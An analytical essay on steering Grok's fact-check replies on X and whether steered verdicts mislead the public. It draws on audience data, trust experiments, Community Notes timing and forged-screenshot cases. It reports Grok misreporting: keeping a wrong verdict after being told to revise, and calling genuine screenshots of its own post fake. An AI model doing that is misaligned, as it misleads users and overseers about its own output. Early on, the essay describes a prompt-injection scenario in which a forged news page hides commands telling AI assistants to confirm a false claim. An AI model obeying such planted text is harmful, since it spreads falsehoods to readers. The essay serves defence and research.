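An assistant that readily declines to give a verdict also gives attackers an easier goal. Someone who cannot persuade it that a true report is false may only need to post enough contradictory material to make it decline. Grok rarely declines at present, as Wack and Warren's data showed.

### One steered request with every defence in place

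Suppose a mayor has postponed a vote on the flood-defence budget but has not cancelled anything. A post says she has cancelled the budget, and ten replies cite a friend at the council. A fake local newspaper website carries a forged council minute, and the page contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to report the cancellation as confirmed. A user then asks, "@grok why did the mayor cancel the flood-defence budget? One word."

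| Defence | Effect on this request | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral restatement | The model asks whether the mayor cancelled the budget and drops the one-word limit | The replies, the minute and the hidden command |
| Splitting into questions | The model asks whether the budget exists, whether the mayor changed it and whether the change was a cancellation | The minute answers all three |
| Ranking of instructions | The model usually ignores the hidden command | The minute, and the few cases where the command works |
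| Marking as unverified | The ten replies count as one rumour | The minute, still the only document on the subject |
| Three wordings | All three answers say the mayor probably cancelled it | An error that the answers share |
| Option to decline | The model declines only if it distrusts the minute | A confident wrong verdict if it doesn't |

By a rough estimate, most of the remaining risk comes from the forgery. Suppose that the model obeys the hidden command in 4% of 1,000 requests like this one, about the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. That produces 40 wrong verdicts. Suppose also that the forgery persuades it in 28% of the other 960 cases, the rate at which false evidence overturned confident right answers in the most resistant models that Sun and colleagues tested. That adds about 269, for a total of 309. A perfect defence against hidden commands would still leave 280. Both rates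 come from other models and tasks, and 28% is probably too low for a story the model has no prior knowledge of.

An operator could bar the assistant from settling a claim about a public body from a user-supplied document until the body or an independent news outlet confirms it. This rule would stop most of the 269. But if the mayor really had cancelled the budget and a councillor had leaked the genuine minute, the rule would also make the assistant withhold a correct verdict until someone confirmed it. The operator can use Bayes' rule to set the right balance only if it knows how often such minutes are forged. Someone can also forge the confirmation, so the software needs a reliable way to tell the council's own website from a copy.

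## Whether a steered verdict misleads the public

Someone who gets Grok to confirm a false report about a mayor has produced one wrong answer. Whether the public ends up worse informed depends on what happens to that answer next. The argument for concern has four premises:

1. People can steer some verdicts.
2. Other people see those verdicts.
3. The people who see them believe them.
4. Corrections arrive too late, or reach too few of those people.

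The experiments on leading questions, planted context and persistent argument support the first premise well, but nobody has measured how often steering succeeds in Grok's public replies. The evidence on audiences is more uneven.

### How many people see a reply

Most of Grok's replies get few views. Mei and colleagues checked 35,375 of them after 48 hours and found that half had 20 or fewer views, while the posts that opened the conversations had a median of 39,304. About three quarters of the replies had no likes, and 95.2% had no reposts. In the earlier sample that Bobek and colleagues collected, the median reply had 44 views.

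Part of the gap comes from who tagged Grok and when. The people who tagged it had far fewer followers than the original posters, and they did so a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, when most of the attention had probably passed. The two medians also overstate the gap somewhat, because threads with more Grok replies had more chances to enter the sample.

Migliarini and colleagues made the comparison fairer by excluding the opening posts and measuring Grok's replies against people's replies in the same thread. Grok's replies drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. This gap doesn't show that people disbelieve Grok, because someone who reads a verdict and moves on is recorded only as a view.

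The average reply in the data from Mei and colleagues had 147 views, far above the median. If 1,000 steered replies followed the same pattern, they would get 147,000 views in total, and the 500 least-viewed would account for at most 10,000. The other 500 would get at least 93% of the views.

The total audience is also larger than one would guess from the median. Grok posted about 13,000 replies an hour, and at 147 views each, they drew about 46 million views a day. Roughly a fifth of the exchanges were fact-checks, which received about 10 million of those views if they drew an average audience. Steering 1% of the fact-checks would affect about 100,000 views a day across nearly 700 replies.

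Posts reach far more people than Grok's replies to them. Grok answered 312 times about the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport that DFRLab followed. At the average of 147 views per reply, those answers would have had about 46,000 views, less than 1% of the video's 6.8 million. Replies in such a busy thread probably drew more than the average, but even ten times as many views would be only about 7%.

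### Verdicts that travel further

View counts don't include people who see a verdict in a screenshot that someone with a large following posts elsewhere. In the best-documented example, Grok wrongly dated footage of Boston's "No Kings" protest to 2017, apparently because of an unapproved Community Note. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, reshared a post containing the footage and asked why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". PolitiFact rated the claim false, and the post later disappeared from Cruz's account.

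How much Grok contributed is less clear. That's Nonsense says politicians and influencers based posts on Grok's answers, while CJR traces Cruz's post to screenshots of the draft note. PolitiFact says only that Grok might have contributed, and Cruz's office did not answer its questions. Cruz repeated a false claim that Grok had endorsed, but he might have done so without Grok.

An Arizona Republic column by EJ Montini spread Grok's answer to a loaded question. Montini asked how likely it was, from 1 to 100, that Donald Trump was "a Putin-compromised asset", and told Grok to consider public information since 1980 and Trump's "failure to ever say anything negative about Putin". Grok put the likelihood at 75% to 85%. Raw Story repeated the figure in its headline, *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot estimates '75-85% likelihood Trump is a Putin-compromised asset'*, and Futurism also reported it.

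The prompt gave selected evidence for one side and presented as fact something Grok should have checked. Without Grok's answer to a neutral version, nobody can tell how much of the 75% to 85% came from the wording. Both articles described the prompt, so a careful reader could discount the number, but someone who saw only the headline could not.

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (January 2026) criticised Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and other outlets for reporting that Grok had "apologized" for generating non-consensual intimate images and was fixing its safeguards. Grok had written the apology because a user asked for one. Although the apology was not a fact-check, the case shows how national news outlets can report a statement that one person requested as if it were the company's position.

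In these cases, the answer spread because a politician or a news outlet found it useful. One steered verdict that suits a person with a large audience may therefore matter more than a thousand that nobody repeats.

### Whether people believe a wrong verdict

In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 US participants, Renault and colleagues tested whether AI fact-checks persuade people. Their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, reports that seeing the fact-checks made beliefs meaningfully more accurate, with effects comparable in size to those in studies of professional fact-checking. This suggests that people could find a steered verdict just as credible, though the overall gain in accuracy does not show how a wrong verdict affects beliefs.

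He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence. They had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, question a chatbot about each one, and rate it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 and searched either left-leaning or right-leaning news sites. In the first study, participants used both bots, and in the second, they chose one. The bots labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, and He and colleagues also measured what happened after the wrong labels:

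| Headline | Bot's verdict | Average change in trust, first study | Average change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People's trust fell by about a full point when the bot called true news false, two to four times as much as it rose when the bot called false news true. By this measure, steering an assistant into denying a real event does more damage than steering it into endorsing an invented one. The error about the Boston footage was of the more harmful kind. Full Fact describes another from September 2025, when Grok and some users wrongly claimed that a police video of a London rally showed an anti-lockdown protest from five years earlier.

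By the same figures, a bot does as much good as harm when about half of its verdicts on true headlines are correct. For false headlines, the break-even share is between a quarter and just over a third. An assistant that people occasionally steer can therefore leave its readers better informed on average, while misleading those who see the steered verdicts.

Steering an assistant into an inconclusive verdict may also make people doubt a true report. When the bot called a true headline unverifiable, trust fell by 0.63 points in the first study but rose by 0.19 in the second.

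These effects are probably larger than those on X. Participants had to question the bot before re-rating a headline, whereas a person scrolling past a reply gives it much less attention. The wrong verdicts were also on headlines that were hard for the bots to judge, and people may have been less sure of those to begin with.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that fact-checks from an early ChatGPT could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. A change in belief may also have little effect on behaviour. According to the LSE USAPP blog (2025), a fact-checking label cut the share of people who engaged with a misleading post by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

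### What Grok's name adds

Fact-checks still seem to persuade people who know AI was involved. In three experiments with 3,978 participants, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) labelled fact-checks as written by people or assisted by AI (*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*). The fact-checks improved participants' judgement even when the label mentioned AI.

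Renault and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew which model had written them, but not to Perplexity's. Users who ask Grok for fact-checks on X are much more likely to be Republicans, so Republicans probably trust its answers more. The condition that showed the model's name is the realistic one, because every public reply comes from the @grok account.

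He and colleagues found much weaker effects of politics. Participants mostly recognised which way a bot leaned, but its distance from their own views mattered only slightly, and only for true headlines that were also far from their politics. However, these bots had no famous owner, and participants learned each bot's leaning from a list of the news outlets it used. Grok already has a reputation and is associated with Elon Musk, which may explain why its name divides people when a political slant alone hardly does.

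People's expectations matter as well, because they would learn little from a "true" if they thought the bot approved everything. In September 2026, Wack and Warren had a survey company ask 1,000 US adults how often Grok answers "true" when asked to check a claim. The median answer was in the 45% to 54% range. That fits the actual share of 51.4% among posts that Grok called either true or false. If mixed answers and refusals count, the actual share was 40%, and the public's estimate was somewhat too high.

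Americans therefore don't seem to think Grok automatically confirms the claims it checks, so its verdicts could persuade them. But the survey did not ask whether they trust those verdicts, and people who think Grok answers at random would also expect it to say "true" about half the time. The range from 45% to 54% was also the middle of seven options, which people who have no idea may well choose.

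A steered verdict might also meet less resistance because it comes from a bot. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 replies that corrected a false claim through Grok with 50 that people wrote themselves. The claims were about elections, vaccines, immigration, climate change and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 replies people wrote themselves (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the Grok replies had.

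The difference is too large to be chance, although with only 50 cases the true rate for Grok could be as high as about 7%. The comparison is also not exact, because Caramancion counted a bare question to Grok as a correction if it appeared in the right setting, and "is this true?" gives an opponent less to be angry about than "this is false". The study counted only attacks on the person who posted the correction, while Mei and colleagues saw many users insult Grok itself. Most importantly, it measured hostility and not belief, and people who don't insult the person correcting them may still ignore the correction.

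### Whether corrections arrive in time

On X, the usual public correction is a Community Note, which usually appears after Grok has replied. Bobek and colleagues found that for 85.7% of posts that eventually received an approved note, users had called on Grok before the note appeared. The first approved note came a median of 21 hours after the post. In Wack and Warren's newer data, only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note (5.7%) already had one when the first user asked Grok.

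The system has a larger gap for true posts, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts were accurate on 1,557 of the posts that users had asked Grok about, and X displayed none of them. If someone steers Grok into calling a true post false, readers won't see a note under the post confirming that it is accurate. This is also the kind of error that reduced trust the most in the experiments by He and colleagues.

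Contributors can still attach a note to Grok's own reply, but the note may not change Grok's verdict. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reports that in March 2026 Grok misidentified a real video of fire in Tehran's drainage canals as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. Users added notes to the reply and supplied footage of the wildfire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told the bot to revise its answer in light of the Community Note. Grok replied that it had rechecked its sources, and it did not change its verdict.

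Grok's false answers can persist after it corrects them. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* quotes a user who still insisted that some photographs came from Afghanistan two days after Grok had withdrawn the claim. The user accused Grok of being "full of it" for the correction. In the Boston case, Grok gave the right date after two days, but The Alaska Current reports that a columnist who had repeated the false date did not retract it.

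Grok may also weaken Community Notes, the system that corrects it. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used earlier trends to estimate how Community Notes would have developed without the bot. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell significantly below that estimate. Bobek and colleagues found no sign of this on individual posts, where the number of requests to Grok did not predict whether a post received an approved note. Both results can be true, since people may take part less overall without avoiding the posts that Grok has answered. Another change on X that spring could also explain the decline.

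Most steered verdicts reach so few people that a correction would have almost no audience. If 20 people saw the reply, one of them was the person who asked for it, and nobody is likely to write a note for the other 19. Slow corrections matter mainly for the few verdicts that spread.

### Forged screenshots

Anyone can edit a screenshot in a few minutes to show Grok calling a rumour true. This works every time and for any claim, whereas a leading question or forged council minutes may not change the verdict. If screenshots are so easy to fake, better defences against steering might do little to protect the public.

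People forge posts, and Grok sometimes treats them as real. In June 2025 an account on X shared a fake screenshot of a post in which Musk taunted Stephen Miller, a White House aide, about his wife. According to Lead Stories (2025), Grok told a user that the post "likely existed and was deleted", and Musk then replied that it was fake. Gizmodo describes a similar hoax about Musk's medical history. When a user asked whether the post was real, Grok discussed whether its supposed author had broken a non-disclosure agreement, as though she had written it.

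In both cases the forged post was the easy part, and a real reply from Grok made it more convincing, so the two methods can work together. A hoaxer can fake the claim and let strangers ask Grok about it in neutral wording, and any confirmation will be a real reply.

A real reply can also withstand checking. Anyone can open the @grok account and see whether the reply exists, what the user asked and what came before it in the thread, so a reporter or an opponent who looks will quickly expose a forged answer. The outlets that wrote about Grok's apology could point to a post that Grok had really published, which they could not have done with an edited image. A forgery may be good enough for an audience that never checks, but a real reply is more useful to someone who wants press coverage or wants to win an argument with people who can see the thread.

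The check also exposes the person who steered the bot, because the leading question sits directly above the answer. This protects only readers who look, and only while the posts remain online. A screenshot can also crop the question out. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports that in July 2025 Grok wrote about Musk's dealings with Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. The post spread widely and disappeared almost a day later. Grok then told users that genuine screenshots of it were fake, so asking Grok is not a reliable way to find out whether it wrote something.

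A real reply from Grok may still be unusual. Mantzarlis describes a public dashboard that lists the posts with the most English-language requests for a Grok fact-check, along with the number of requests and the median reply. If Grok usually said "false", readers can see there that a single extracted "true" is an exception. But the dashboard covers only the most-questioned posts. A rumour about a mayor's budget may have only one reply, and a reader who doubts that reply would have to ask again, in neutral wording and in a new thread.
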